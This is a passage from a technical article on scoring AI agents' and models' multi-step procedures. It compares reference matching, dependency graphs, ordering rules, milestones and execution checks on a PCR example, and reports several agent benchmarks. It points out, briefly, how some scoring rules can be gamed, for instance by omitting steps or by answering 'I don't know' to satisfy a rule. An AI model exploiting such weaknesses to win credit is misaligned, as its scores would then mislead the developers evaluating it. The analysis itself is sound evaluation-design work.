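| Write a plan but don't enforce it | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0 (of 44 runs) |
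| Follow an unchecked plan | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.88 (of 106 runs) |
| Check the plan, then follow it | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0 (of 12 runs) |

The last two methods succeeded equally often in the end, but the agent with the unchecked plan made at least one failed call in more than half of its runs and usually recovered. The pattern was more extreme with Llama-4 Maverick, which completed 148 of the 200 tasks when following an unchecked plan, 138 of them after a failed call.

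Whether this matters depends on what a failed step does. Recovery is easy in these tests because the software rejects bad calls without changing anything, so a failed attempt to delete a contact wastes a few seconds. If a sample floats out of a gel, however, the sample is gone, and the technician needs more of it to try again.

The recovery rate should always appear beside the number of runs with an error, because the rate is easy to misread on its own. Checking the plan first produced a recovery rate of zero, but only 12 runs needed to recover. The unchecked plan looks much better on this measure because it led to many errors that the agent could correct.

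A run can also fail even when every step is executable. For example, an agent can call the right tool with a valid but wrong booking number. On 164 airline and retail tasks, GPT-5.4 without a separate plan made only valid calls in 95% of its runs, but no method completed more than 51% of the tasks with that model. Checking plans in advance gave no consistent advantage on these tasks, possibly because customers' replies made the plans outdated.

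### Choosing a rule by purpose

Under follow-through scoring, each of the three failed candidates in the table below loses credit for one step, because each made one mistake. The table uses the gate that checks both whether the steps are present and whether they are in order.

| Candidate | Gate | Follow-through | Normalised depth | Reaches the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CABDEFG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
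| ABCEDFG | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.43 | No |
| ACDEFG | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.33 | No |
| ABCDEF | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 | No |

The grader should gate when the score is meant to show whether somebody can use the output. If a protocol produces no copied DNA, a perfect description of the gel step is of no use to a laboratory, but a follow-through score of 0.86 could still persuade the laboratory to try the protocol.

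Follow-through credit is fairer when the score is meant to measure what the author can do. A developer comparing two models needs to see that one left out the thermal cycler but can handle gels, because that model has one step to improve, not five. If the developer can run the model again, giving it a correct result for the failed step is a stronger test, since it then has to do the later steps with material that works.

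First-error depth is most useful for finding where to start a repair and for evaluating agents whose actions are hard to undo. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account on its second call and corrects it on its tenth, it may reach the right end state, but its operator will still want to know that the second call misdirected the payment.

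## Comparing the output with a reference sequence

Checklists, gates and follow-through credit all require a judgment about every step. Trajectory matching takes less work because an expert writes one good sequence of steps, the reference, and a program then compares outputs with it. The comparison takes a fraction of a second, gives the same score every time and often needs no judge. But an output can match the reference closely and still fail, or differ from it and still work. On every standard measure, at least one of the failed PCR protocols scores as well as the one that works.

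### Pairing the steps

A program can't compare the order of steps in two sequences until the steps have been matched. Matching is easy when the steps are labelled A to G, but real outputs rarely describe a step in the same words as the reference.

Tool calls are the easiest case, since each has a name and a set of arguments (the inputs to the tool). *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditKIT, an evaluation library with three main pairing rules. Name pairing requires only the same tool. Subset pairing also requires every argument in the reference but allows extra ones, and exact pairing requires identical arguments. If the reference call is a $40 refund and the agent refunds $400, name pairing counts the two calls as a match. Exact pairing rejects the $400 refund, but it also rejects a $40 refund that adds an optional note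 to the customer.

A program can also pair calls in a way that leaves a correct call unmatched. Suppose the reference has two searches, one for flights to Paris and one for flights to Paris on Friday, and the agent makes both, starting with Friday. Under subset pairing, the agent's Friday search fits either reference call. If the program pairs it with the general search, the agent's general search can't match the remaining reference call, which requires a date, so one of the two correct calls counts as wrong. AuditKIT avoids this by finding the largest possible set of pairs, known as a maximum bipartite matching. Arora and colleagues found the simpler first-fit method in three other evaluation tools.

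Agents also retry failed calls. *GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that analyse geographic data, checks the parameters in the agent's last attempt at each step, so an agent that corrects a failed call loses no credit for the first attempt. This is reasonable only when a failed call does no lasting harm.

Steps in written protocols usually need to be paired by meaning. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from about 27,000 protocols, uses a language model to turn each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A step counts as covered if its list has a similarity of at least 0.7 to the list for any step in the other protocol, so one step can match several. This helps when an author puts mixing the dye and loading the gel in one sentence, which can then match both D and E. But a vague sentence can also get credit for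 several steps, and an unusually worded step can get none.

Pairing mistakes can lower a score more than real mistakes in the protocol do. Steps A and D both involve mixing PCR material. If the program swapped them when pairing the steps of a flawless protocol, it would record ABCDEFG as DBCAEFG. The protocol's score on Kendall's tau, an order measure defined below, would fall from 1.00 to 0.52, which is lower than the score of any of the four candidates. Somebody should read a sample of the pairs before trusting the scores.

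### The common measures

Once the steps are paired, a program can compare the sequences in several ways:

- Exact match is 1 if the output has the same steps in the same order, with nothing missing or added, and 0 otherwise.
- In-order match is 1 if every reference step appears in the reference order. Extra steps are allowed.
- Any-order match is 1 if every reference step appears in any order. Extra steps are allowed here too.
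- Precision is the number of matched steps divided by the number of steps in the output. Recall is the number of matched steps divided by the number in the reference.
- The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest series of steps that both sequences contain in the same order, even with other steps in between. Its length is usually divided by the number of reference steps.
- Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other.
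- Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of steps:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, and random orders average 0. With ABCDEFG as the reference, the candidates score as follows:

| Measure | CABDEFG (works) | ABCEDFG | ACDEFG | ABCDEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
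| Any-order match | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| LCS ÷ 7 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Edit distance (lower is better) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau, on shared steps | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fatal reordering, ABCEDFG, does at least as well as the working protocol on every row, so no pass mark or combination of pass marks can accept the working protocol and reject the fatal one.

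All the candidates get the same LCS score, because each has six steps in the reference order. The omissions score better on edit distance, because leaving out a step counts as one edit, while moving it counts as two, a deletion and an insertion. Some versions count a swap of neighbouring steps as a single edit, which would reduce the fatal reordering's distance to 1 and leave the harmless one's at 2.

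Tau gives the working protocol the lowest score. Casting the gel first reverses two of the 21 pairs, C with A and C with B, so tau is (19 − 2) ÷ 21 = 0.81. The experiment still works because both pairs can go in either order. Loading the gel before adding the dye ruins the experiment but reverses only one pair, so tau is (20 − 1) ÷ 21 = 0.90. Tau depends only on how many pairs are reversed, not on the consequences of reversing them.

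The omissions get a perfect tau because tau covers only the steps that both sequences contain. An answer containing only "mix the PCR reaction, then run the thermal cycler" would also score 1.00. Dividing by all 21 pairs in the reference would reduce both omissions to 0.71 but would not change the scores of the two reorderings.

Extra steps cause a similar problem. In-order match accepts a protocol with a harmful extra step, flushing the loaded wells, and one with a harmless extra step, labelling a tube. Both protocols have a precision of 7 ÷ 8, or 0.88.

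### Matching laboratory protocols

*BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023), an early project in biology, avoided most of the pairing problem by restricting the model to a fixed list of functions, so the grader could pair steps by name. GPT-4 first converted 100 protocols into pseudocode, written as a sequence of calls to named functions. A scientist checked the code line by line, and 59 of the protocols needed no changes. Another model then received a protocol's title, a short description and the list of functions, and had to write the sequence.

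O'Donoghue and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the function calls, and divided the edit distance by the number of calls in the reference. They scored a call's arguments only if the function was right, so that one mistake didn't count twice. In a related test, models had to predict the next function in a partly written protocol. GPT-4 was right 70.6% of the time when the functions were listed in the order GPT-4 had defined them, which tended to match the protocol's order. When the list was shuffled, its accuracy fell to 57.0%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 65% to 36.1%. A grader that supplies a list of steps or tools should therefore shuffle it.

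In BioProBench's ordering task, a model must restore the original order of a shuffled protocol. The best of ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, restored it exactly in 51.8% of cases, with a tau of 0.81. ProAgent, which looks up related protocols before answering, reached 71% and 0.89. Some of its advantage may come from learning how authors usually arrange their steps, as well as which orders work.

Newer models would probably do better, but alternative valid orders limit how high these scores can go. A system that chose at random among the four valid orders of the PCR protocol would match the reference 25% of the time and have an average tau of 0.90, the same as the fatal reordering, even though all its answers would be correct. Experts checked every test question for procedural logic, among other things, which may have removed some ambiguous cases.

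The benchmark's tau also gives long protocols more weight. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, gives a formula that adds up the agreeing and disagreeing pairs over all protocols before dividing. A 20-step protocol has 190 pairs and a five-step one has 10, so the longer protocol counts 19 times as much. Averaging a separate tau for each protocol would weight them equally.

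Liu and colleagues had models write whole protocols and measured step recall and precision using the 0.7 similarity threshold. The best recall was 42.8%, and they conclude from this that models left out more than half of the necessary steps. That conclusion is too strong, because some steps may have been present in different words or at a different level of detail. They tested the threshold on examples, and their step scores agreed with a language model judge better than keyword overlap did. But these scores ignore order, so both PCR reorderings would get full marks.

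### Thoth's SCORE reward

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism*, used agreement with a reference to train Thoth, a model that writes biology protocols. Their reward, SCORE, is a product of four terms:

SCORE = format × consistency × step count × content

The first two are 1 or 0. They check that the response has the required sections, and that its structured list of steps matches its prose. If the output has d more or fewer steps than the reference, the step-count term is

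cos(πd ÷ 2M) if d is less than M, and 0 otherwise

where M is 60% of the number of reference steps, rounded down, with a minimum of 1. A further penalty applies to wordy steps. The content term is

order + average of m × (objects + ½ parameters) over the paired steps

The object and parameter scores measure overlap with the reference, from 0 to 1. The factor m reduces the credit for a step that has moved from position j in the reference to position i in the output:

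m = 1 − (|i − j| ÷ number of reference steps)^1.5

The order score is 1 if the two sequences are identical or if deleting steps from one produces the other, and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues justify this by saying that laboratories may repeat or omit some steps, but a disordered protocol is invalid. The PCR example contradicts both parts of this argument. The harmless reordering scores 0, and both omissions score 1.

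The full calculation for the four candidates assumes that the program pairs every step correctly, that all objects and parameters are right, and that no step is too wordy.

| Candidate | Order | Average for paired steps | Step count | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CABDEFG (works) | 0 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| ABCEDFG | 0 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| ACDEFG | 1 | 1.43 | 0.92 | 2.25 |
| ABCDEF | 1 | 1.50 | 0.92 | 2.31 |

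The maximum is 2.50. The step-count term takes off only 8% for the omissions, and the only other penalty for them is a small deduction in ACDEFG for steps that moved up one place. A protocol that stopped after loading the gel, without applying a current or taking an image, would still get 1.77, well above the working protocol. A model trained on this reward has a much stronger incentive to copy the usual order than to include every step.

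The training made Thoth's protocols more like the references. With an order term in the reward, 25.5% of the protocols passed the strict order rule and tau was 0.73, compared with 12.8% and 0.48 without it. Sun and colleagues describe these as measures of "executability", but none involves carrying out a protocol, so an improvement could come from avoiding real mistakes or from adopting the references' conventions.

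The level of detail also affects the results. GPT-5 passed the strict order rule in only 11.4% of cases, less than half the rate of the older ChatGPT-4o, and did much worse on the step-count measure. Sun and colleagues say that reasoning models often write protocols too complex for laboratory use. They may be right, but O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that authors can correctly describe the same technique in one line or several paragraphs, so one can't tell from a low score against a short reference whether the extra detail was a fault.

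### Matching an agent's tool calls

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) includes three of these measures. According to its *Evaluation Criteria*, developers can choose EXACT (the default), IN_ORDER or ANY_ORDER matching. Each mode scores every exchange with the user as 1 or 0, and the final score is the average. If the PCR steps were tool calls, EXACT and IN_ORDER would fail all four candidates and ANY_ORDER would pass both reorderings, so no mode would pass only the working candidate.

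ANY_ORDER is suitable when no call depends on another. LangChain, which makes a similar tool, gives the example of an agent that must check both the weather and the events in a city.

Different sources use the same names for different measures. In GeoAgentBench, "exact match" is the number of steps that match before the first difference, divided by the number of reference steps. CABDEFG would score 0 because its first step differs, and ABCDEF would score 0.86. The benchmark's in-order score is the LCS divided by the number of reference steps, so it gives partial credit where ADK's in-order score gives none.

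GeoAgentBench also shows that a good sequence of tools can produce a useless result. Its 53 tasks end with a map, which a language model compares with a reference map and scores out of 100. These are the results for GPT-4o working in three ways:

| How the agent worked | Right tools (F1) | In-order score | "Exact match" | Map score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called tools directly | 69.0 | 51.5 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
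| Planned everything, then followed the plan | 83.6 | 61.6 | 58.2 | 3.7 |
| Planned, then adjusted each step as needed | 79.6 | 61.4 | 38.6 | 59.1 |

The second method had the highest score on all three sequence measures but produced almost no usable maps. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent couldn't change its plan after an error such as a bad file path or mismatched coordinates, so one failed call could ruin the task. Their separate measure of whether the tool settings were correct didn't detect the problem either, since the second method scored higher (37.0) than the first (32.5). The third method made the best maps despite having the lowest "exact match" score.

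Listing several acceptable routes can reduce false rejects. AuditKIT compares the run with each route and uses the best fit for all the reference-based measures. With all four valid PCR orders listed, CABDEFG would get full marks. Arora and colleagues call the result optimistic because the program uses the run itself to choose the route. For example, CABEDFG casts the gel first, which is acceptable, but wrongly loads it before adding the dye. Its LCS score is 0.71 against the original reference and 0.86 against the best of the four routes.

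The higher score is arguably fairer, since only one step is really out of place. But adding routes can never lower a partial score, so scores from tasks with different numbers of routes aren't directly comparable. With an all-or-nothing exact match, extra routes don't cause false accepts as long as every route works. When many steps can move, listing every route becomes impractical, and a dependency graph is a better way to accept every valid order.

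### How often valid alternatives fail

The number of valid orders can grow quickly. If a procedure prepares two materials separately, in five steps each, there are 252 ways to interleave the steps, and exact match accepts only one. People and models don't choose among these orders at random, so the actual rate of false rejects is lower than 251 in 252 and depends on how often competent ones depart from the usual order.

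Direct measurements are hard to find because they require outputs that somebody has matched against a reference and also tested independently. GeoAgentBench comes close to providing one. In the third method, the best model averaged 79.0 for its maps but only 45.5% on "exact match". The exact-match average can't be lower than the share of runs with a perfect score, so at most 45.5% of the runs matched the whole reference. A grader that required an exact match would have failed at least 54% of them.

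Even if every matching run had produced a perfect map, the maps in those rejected runs would still have had to average at least 61 out of 100 to bring the overall average to 79.0, assuming that both figures are averages over the same tasks. This suggests that many runs that left the reference path produced at least partly correct maps, but it doesn't give a false reject rate, since a map that scores 61 may still contain serious errors.

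The strict order rule rejected about three-quarters of Thoth's protocols. The share it rejected wrongly can be no higher than that, but only a laboratory or an expert reader could find the actual figure.

### When one reference is fair

A fixed reference is fair when the order is itself required. In *Agent WARPP*, Mazzolenis and Zhang (2025) built customer service agents for banking, flights and hospital payments. These agents must follow workflows written in advance, and the agent that carries out the customer's request can't start until another agent has verified the customer's identity.

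Such workflows still need more than one reference if they have branches. In one example from Mazzolenis and Zhang, the agent should skip verification if the customer's address is current, so the reference has to be the path that applies to that customer.

Comparison with a reference sequence also suits translation tasks. *ProtoAct* (2026) tests systems that turn written protocols into robot actions, using 22 protocols with an average of about 44 actions each. The written protocol gives an order, which the system should preserve. If the robot's instructions move a step, someone should check why, even if the new order might work.

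ADK also recommends matching for regression tests, which check whether an update has changed behaviour that used to be correct. The reference can be last week's successful run. A mismatch shows the developer which runs to inspect, but it doesn't prove that the new version is worse.

Matching can also help diagnose a known failure. ABCEDFG first differs from the reference at the fourth step, where the sample goes into the gel without dye. But CABDEFG differs at the first step, where nothing is wrong, so it is best to establish that an output has failed before using the reference to look for the cause.

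## Accepting every valid order instead of one reference

With a dependency graph, a program can test an answer against every valid order without listing any of them. It checks that all the steps are present and that each step comes after its prerequisites. The harmless reordering CABDEFG passes this test, and the other three PCR candidates fail it.

Giving partial credit is harder, and so is scoring runs with extra, repeated or conditional steps. The main methods measure the distance to the nearest valid order, align a log with a process model, apply ordering rules, or check for milestones. They differ most in how they treat unanticipated steps.

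### Distance to the nearest valid order

Proof Blocks, a program for university mathematics courses, gives students the lines of a proof to drag into order, sometimes with extra lines that don't belong. The instructor records which lines depend on which, and any order that respects those dependencies gets full marks. For other answers, Poulsen, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Feedback and Partial Credit Grading for Proof Blocks Problems*, count the fewest insertions and deletions, d, that would turn the answer into some valid order. If a correct proof has n lines,

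score = max(0, n − d) ÷ n

Their algorithm finds d by repairing the answer:

1. List every pair of steps in the wrong order, meaning that a path of arrows leads from the later one to the earlier one.
2. Find the smallest set of steps that includes at least one member of every such pair (a minimum vertex cover), and delete those steps.
3. Delete any steps that belong to no valid order.
4. Count the insertions needed to bring the answer back to n steps, and add the deletions.

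In ABCEDFG, the only wrong pair is E and D. Fixing it takes two edits, deleting one of the steps and reinserting it in the right place. In CEFGABD, where the gel is imaged before the PCR is mixed, E, F and G each come before A, B and D, which makes nine wrong pairs. Moving three steps fixes them all, so the distance is 6 and the score is 0.14.

| Candidate | Edits to nearest valid order | Score |
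|---|---|---|
| CABDEFG (works) | 0 | 1.00 |
| ABCEDFG | 2 | 0.71 |
| ACDEFG | 1 | 0.86 |
| ABCDEF | 1 | 0.86 |

Only the working protocol gets full marks, but the early and late omissions tie because distance doesn't measure consequences.

Leaving a step out lowers the score less than misplacing it, as with the distance to a single reference. ABCEFG, which never adds the dye, scores 0.86, although it loses the sample just as ABCEDFG does. A model trained on this score could learn to drop any step whose position it was unsure of. Poulsen and colleagues give every line equal weight so that instructors don't have to set weights for each problem, though some instructors have asked to set them.

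The obvious alternative, comparing the answer with each valid order in turn, soon becomes slow. Poulsen and colleagues timed both methods on 7,427 student submissions to 42 problems. One 16-line proof had 33,264 valid orders, and grading a submission took an average of 1.7 seconds by comparison and about 5 milliseconds with their algorithm. The algorithm's running time depends on the length of the answer, not on the number of valid orders.

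To build a dependency graph, annotators only mark which steps must come before others, so they don't have to list every valid order. This addresses an objection in *Beyond the Final Answer*, which proposes grading agents without a reference and argues that annotating every valid trajectory is prohibitively expensive. Procedures that can be completed by alternative routes take more work to annotate. *Choose Your Own Solution* (2025) extends Proof Blocks grading to problems with optional lines and stores the alternative solutions in a single graph.

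### Aligning a log with a process model

Process mining, the study of how organisations carry out routine work such as insurance claims, uses a related method called alignment. It compares an event log, the record of what happened, with a model of the permitted process. The two advance side by side, and each move has a cost:

- The log and the model advance by the same step: cost 0.
- Only the log advances, because it contains a step that the model doesn't allow at that point: usually cost 1.
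- Only the model advances, because it requires a step that the log doesn't contain: usually cost 1.

The program searches for the alignment with the lowest total cost. The fitness score is then

fitness = 1 − (lowest total cost ÷ cost if nothing matched)

To find the denominator, the program treats every logged step as extra and every step on the model's lowest-penalty complete route as missing. With equal penalties, each PCR candidate's total is the same as its Proof Blocks distance. The penalties can also differ. The last column shows the results when the penalty for leaving out the thermal cycler is 5.

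| Candidate | Fitness, equal costs | Fitness, missing B costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CABDEFG (works) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ABCEDFG | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ACDEFG | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| ABCDEF | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The higher cost separates the two omissions, but somebody has to choose it, as with the weights in a checklist.

A process model can also contain choices, loops and simultaneous branches. One model could therefore accept both running a gel that already contains the stain and staining the gel after the run, while plain dependency graphs would need a separate graph for each.

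### Ordering rules in temporal logic

A grader can also apply separate rules and leave everything else open. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. "No refund before identity is verified" becomes

(not refund) W verify

The operator W ("weak until") means that the left side must hold until the right side happens, or throughout the run if the right side never happens. Two other common operators are G ("always") and F ("eventually"). For example, G(search → F cite) requires that a citation follow every search at some point.

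For the PCR example, each arrow becomes a rule such as "no E until D". These six rules reject ABCEDFG and ACDEFG, but they accept ABCDEF and would even accept an empty answer, because they only forbid doing a step too early. Adding the rule "eventually G" fixes this, because the gel must then be imaged, and the other rules require every step that must come before it. Of the four answers, only CABDEFG passes all seven rules. The other three each break exactly one rule, so they all score 6/7, or 0.86.

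Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use rules of this kind to score the tool calls of AI agents. Their score is

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all the rules)

They sort the rules into six layers:

| Layer | What the rules check | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes the right branch and avoids the wrong one | 2.0 |
| 2 | Arguments given in the prompt are correct | 1.5 |
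| 3 | The whole sequence of calls is in order | 4.0 |
| 4 | Particular pairs of calls are in order | 3.0 |
| 5 | Each tool is called the right number of times | 3.0 |
| 6 | All arguments are correct, including computed ones | 1.0 |

Small differences in how an ordering rule is worded can change which runs pass. AgentLTL's "Before(verify, refund)" requires the first verification to come before the first refund, and it is false if either never happens, so an agent that rightly refuses a refund breaks it but satisfies the weak-until rule. Neither rule catches an agent that verifies one customer and then refunds two. Catching that requires a rule that applies to each customer separately, which AgentLTL allows.

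### What the AgentLTL experiments found

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of task, each at five levels of difficulty. The agents had to follow written procedures with loops and branches, using simple arithmetic tools, and a correct run took between 2 and 50 tool calls. In one setting the agents worked unaided, and in another the program blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent immediately repeated it.

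| Model | Compliance, unaided | Compliance, with blocking | Correct answers, unaided | Correct answers, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 98.9% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 94.4% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 82.8% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 55.6% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 50.8% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 43.3% | 40.3% |
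| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 32.5% | 30.0% |

Blocking raised compliance for five of the seven models. It also raised accuracy by about two points on average, but only because two models improved a lot; accuracy fell for the other five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro became more compliant, but its accuracy fell by 23 points.

One likely reason is that the rules are stricter than the tasks require. For each task, a program generated the rules from a single correct run, so layer 3 requires that run's order. But the tools keep no memory of earlier calls, so two calls that don't use each other's results can go in either order without changing the answer. Unaided, DeepSeek-V4-Pro met only 15.3% of the layer 3 rules and still got 94.4% of the answers right. The prompts do set out a procedure, and an operator may want it followed exactly, but as a test of whether the work was sound, layer 3 has the same weakness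 as comparison with one reference sequence. The warnings may also have confused the stronger models or used up their limited number of calls.

Elkoussy and Perez also trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Compliance made up half of its reward, and the rest came from correct answers and similarity to the reference run. On 39 tasks with patterns that weren't in its training data, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. The comparison is with the model before training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the ordering rules.

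### Listing what is allowed

A rule-based grader accepts anything that the rules don't forbid. Without a rule against flushing the wells after loading, a protocol that washes the sample away can satisfy all seven PCR rules. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) instead describes each task as a finite automaton, a set of states with a list of the actions allowed in each, and counts any unlisted action as harmful. A harmful action leaves the automaton's state unchanged, so the agent can still continue correctly.

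An automaton for the PCR example needs 11 states, one for each set of steps that can be complete at the same time. In ABCEDFG, loading the gel (E) is not allowed because the dye is missing. The automaton doesn't record the loading as done, so F and G aren't allowed either, and three of the seven steps count as harmful. In ACDEFG, which skips B, four of the six steps count as harmful. ABCDEF leaves out G but has no harmful steps, so the grader also has to check that the run reached a final state.

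Michelakis and colleagues also measure the edit distance to the nearest permitted path, the number of unnecessary calls, and how early the harmful calls came. The last of these is

1 − (sum of βᵏ over the harmful calls) ÷ (sum of βᵏ over all calls)

where k is the call's position, counted from zero, and β is between 0 and 1. A smaller β puts more weight on early mistakes. With β = 0.5, ABCEDFG scores 0.91 and ACDEFG scores 0.76. Like first-error depth, this measure can change when an unrelated step moves. ADCEFG omits the same step as ACDEFG but scores only 0.63.

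A list of allowed actions produces false rejects when it omits a harmless action that nobody thought of, while an incomplete set of rules produces false accepts. A list therefore suits short tasks with few tools, and tasks where an unexpected action could do real damage, such as bank transfers. Rules are more practical for long, open-ended tasks, as long as somebody adds to them when new faults appear.

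Some systems combine ordering rules with a check of the result. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark later renamed SOPBench, tests whether agents carry out the required checks before acting for a customer. Its graph can express alternatives, such as verifying a driver by password or by social security number. To pass, an agent must break no rule, leave the database in the right state and make every required check before the action that depends on it. The last condition catches agents that guess correctly without checking. GPT-4o passed 69% of the 663 tasks, and six other models passed between 31% and 49%. These totals don't show how many failures involved order.

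### Milestones and forbidden events

A grader can ignore most of an agent's actions and look only for milestones, which are intermediate states or events that every successful run must reach. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) uses them to score agents that operate a simulated phone. In one task, a user wants to send a text message while cellular service is off. The task has four milestones: service is on, the agent has looked up the contact, the agent has called the messaging tool with the right details, and the message is in the database. The first two can happen in either order, but both must come before the third. Failed attempts along the way don't affect the score.

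The program gives each possible match between a milestone and a moment in the run a similarity from 0 to 1. It then finds the best set of matches that respects the milestone graph:

score = average similarity of the milestones × [no forbidden event]

The square bracket is again 1 for true and 0 for false. Lu and colleagues call forbidden events "minefields" and use them mainly for impossible tasks. In one such task, the agent cannot find out the current time, so any call to the tool that calculates time differences must rely on an invented value and reduces the score to zero. As written, the formula also gives zero to a run that matches only part of a forbidden sequence, such as loading the gel without flushing it, so it is safer to write each forbidden event as a single condition.

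*Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) tests agents on 207 of the benchmark's 1,032 scenarios and counts a run as successful if it scores above 0.55. That threshold can let incomplete runs pass. If each of the seven PCR steps were a milestone, a run that stopped after the fourth, adding the dye, would score 0.57 and count as a success. Requiring the final milestone as well as a minimum average would prevent this.

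Good milestones also take a lot of work to write. Lu and colleagues had one expert write the scenarios and another try to complete them by acting as the agent, then ran at least four rounds of tests with models. They say the work required deep knowledge of the tools and many revisions. If a milestone is something that only the usual route requires, the grader will reject valid alternatives, just as it would with a needless arrow in a dependency graph.

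### Rules that pass because nothing happened

An agent can't break the rule "check identity before paying a refund" in a run where it pays no refund. Suppose that 90 of 100 runs include no refund, and that the agent skips the identity check in five of the other ten. The rule holds in 95% of runs, but the agent followed it in only half of the runs where it applied.

AgentLTL has the same problem with a rule that every file or function named in an answer must appear in something the agent has read. "I don't know" satisfies the rule because it names nothing. When Elkoussy and Perez told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from what it had read, the share of answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but most of the increase came from refusals. Only 3.4% of answers both satisfied the rule and were correct.

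One solution is to add a third verdict, "not applicable". *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for telephone agents, uses it when a call never gave the agent a chance to meet or break a criterion, and leaves that criterion out of the score. The benchmark also has 1,866 checks for required actions and 377 for prohibited ones, so an agent can't do well by doing nothing. It helps to report how many runs triggered each rule alongside any rule-based score.

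### Milestones that don't last

An agent can reach a milestone and then undo it, for example by creating the right reminder and later deleting it. A program that looks for the best match anywhere in the run will still find the reminder. To prevent this, the test writer can forbid the deletion or require the reminder to exist at the end. ToolSandbox can also check that a database hasn't changed between two milestones, which catches damage done in the middle of a run.

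A scorer can also miss a wrong step that the agent later undoes. Michelakis and colleagues describe an agent that transfers money wrongly and then reverses the transfer. If the connection had failed between the two calls, the money would have stayed in the wrong account. An automaton or a rule against the first transfer would catch this error.

### Right tools, wrong data

Many order checks look only at tool names. If an agent looks up one customer's booking and cancels another's, the log still shows "look up, cancel" in the right order. Gupta (2026) states that the sequence checks in *AgentTrustCI*, a testing framework for agents written in Java, don't cover data dependencies between calls. The framework has separate checks for permitted arguments and for whether details in the answer appear in the tool results. Together, the three kinds of check correctly classified all 55 test cases, but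 Gupta had designed each of the 30 faults to be detectable by exactly one kind. The result therefore shows that the software works as intended, but doesn't measure how many faults it would catch in real use.

To catch the wrong cancellation, the grader has to compare the booking number in the second call with the result of the first. ToolSandbox can do this by taking a value from one milestone and requiring it in another. Such mistakes are common enough to affect scores. Of the seven models Mishra and colleagues tested, six were within 6.4 points of one another at choosing the right tool, but overall scores spanned 24.4 points. Most of that gap came from wrong argument values, wrong order, broken rules and what the agents said to callers.

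### Actions that overlap

All the methods so far treat a run as a single sequence, but agents often make several calls at once, and people do too. A student who casts the gel while the thermal cycler is running has started C after B and may finish it first. If the log records only when each step began, it can't show whether the PCR had finished before someone took out the product to mix it with dye. For each arrow u → v, the grader should check that

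end(u) ≤ start(v)

which requires the log to include both times.

A software agent should make simultaneous calls only when they don't depend on each other. It can look up the weather in two cities at once, but it shouldn't turn on cellular service and send a text message at once, since the message may go first and fail. When ToolSandbox detects such a conflict, it always runs the calls in the order that causes the failure, so an agent can't succeed by luck. In 2024, this lowered the scores of some larger models. On tasks where one tool depended on a setting that another controlled, Claude 3 Opus scored 74.5 and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet scored 84.5, because Opus more often made dependent calls at the same time.

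A grader can make the opposite mistake by penalising simultaneous calls that are safe. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the order violations in their experiments to agents that grouped calls instead of making them one by one, but grouping independent calls is harmless when the tools keep no state between calls. Gupta's framework doesn't support simultaneous calls whose order is only partly fixed. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) handles them by generating every path the dependencies permit, including those where the agent calls two independent tools together. It then follows the run one action at a time and discards the paths that no longer fit. This works well for its example with four tools and five paths, but the number of paths grows quickly in longer tasks.

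## Running the output and checking the result

Execution-based checking runs the output and tests the result, so the grader doesn't need to know which step orders are valid. Any order that works passes, and one that makes the procedure fail is caught as long as the environment reacts to the mistake as the real world would.

This is the main argument for Anthropic's advice to grade results over paths. Trajectory matching couldn't distinguish CABDEFG from a failing protocol, but CABDEFG passes a result check even if the check's designer never realised that the gel can be cast first.

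How well this works depends on the environment and the test case. The table below shows the results of three checks on the PCR candidates. The first tests only whether a robot could make each movement. The other two test whether the protocol gives the correct answer when run at a bench, one with a sample that contains the DNA fragment and one with a sample that doesn't.

| Candidate | Robot could do it | Sample with the fragment | Sample without the fragment |
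|---|---|---|---|
| CABDEFG (works) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| ABCEDFG | Pass | Fail | Pass |
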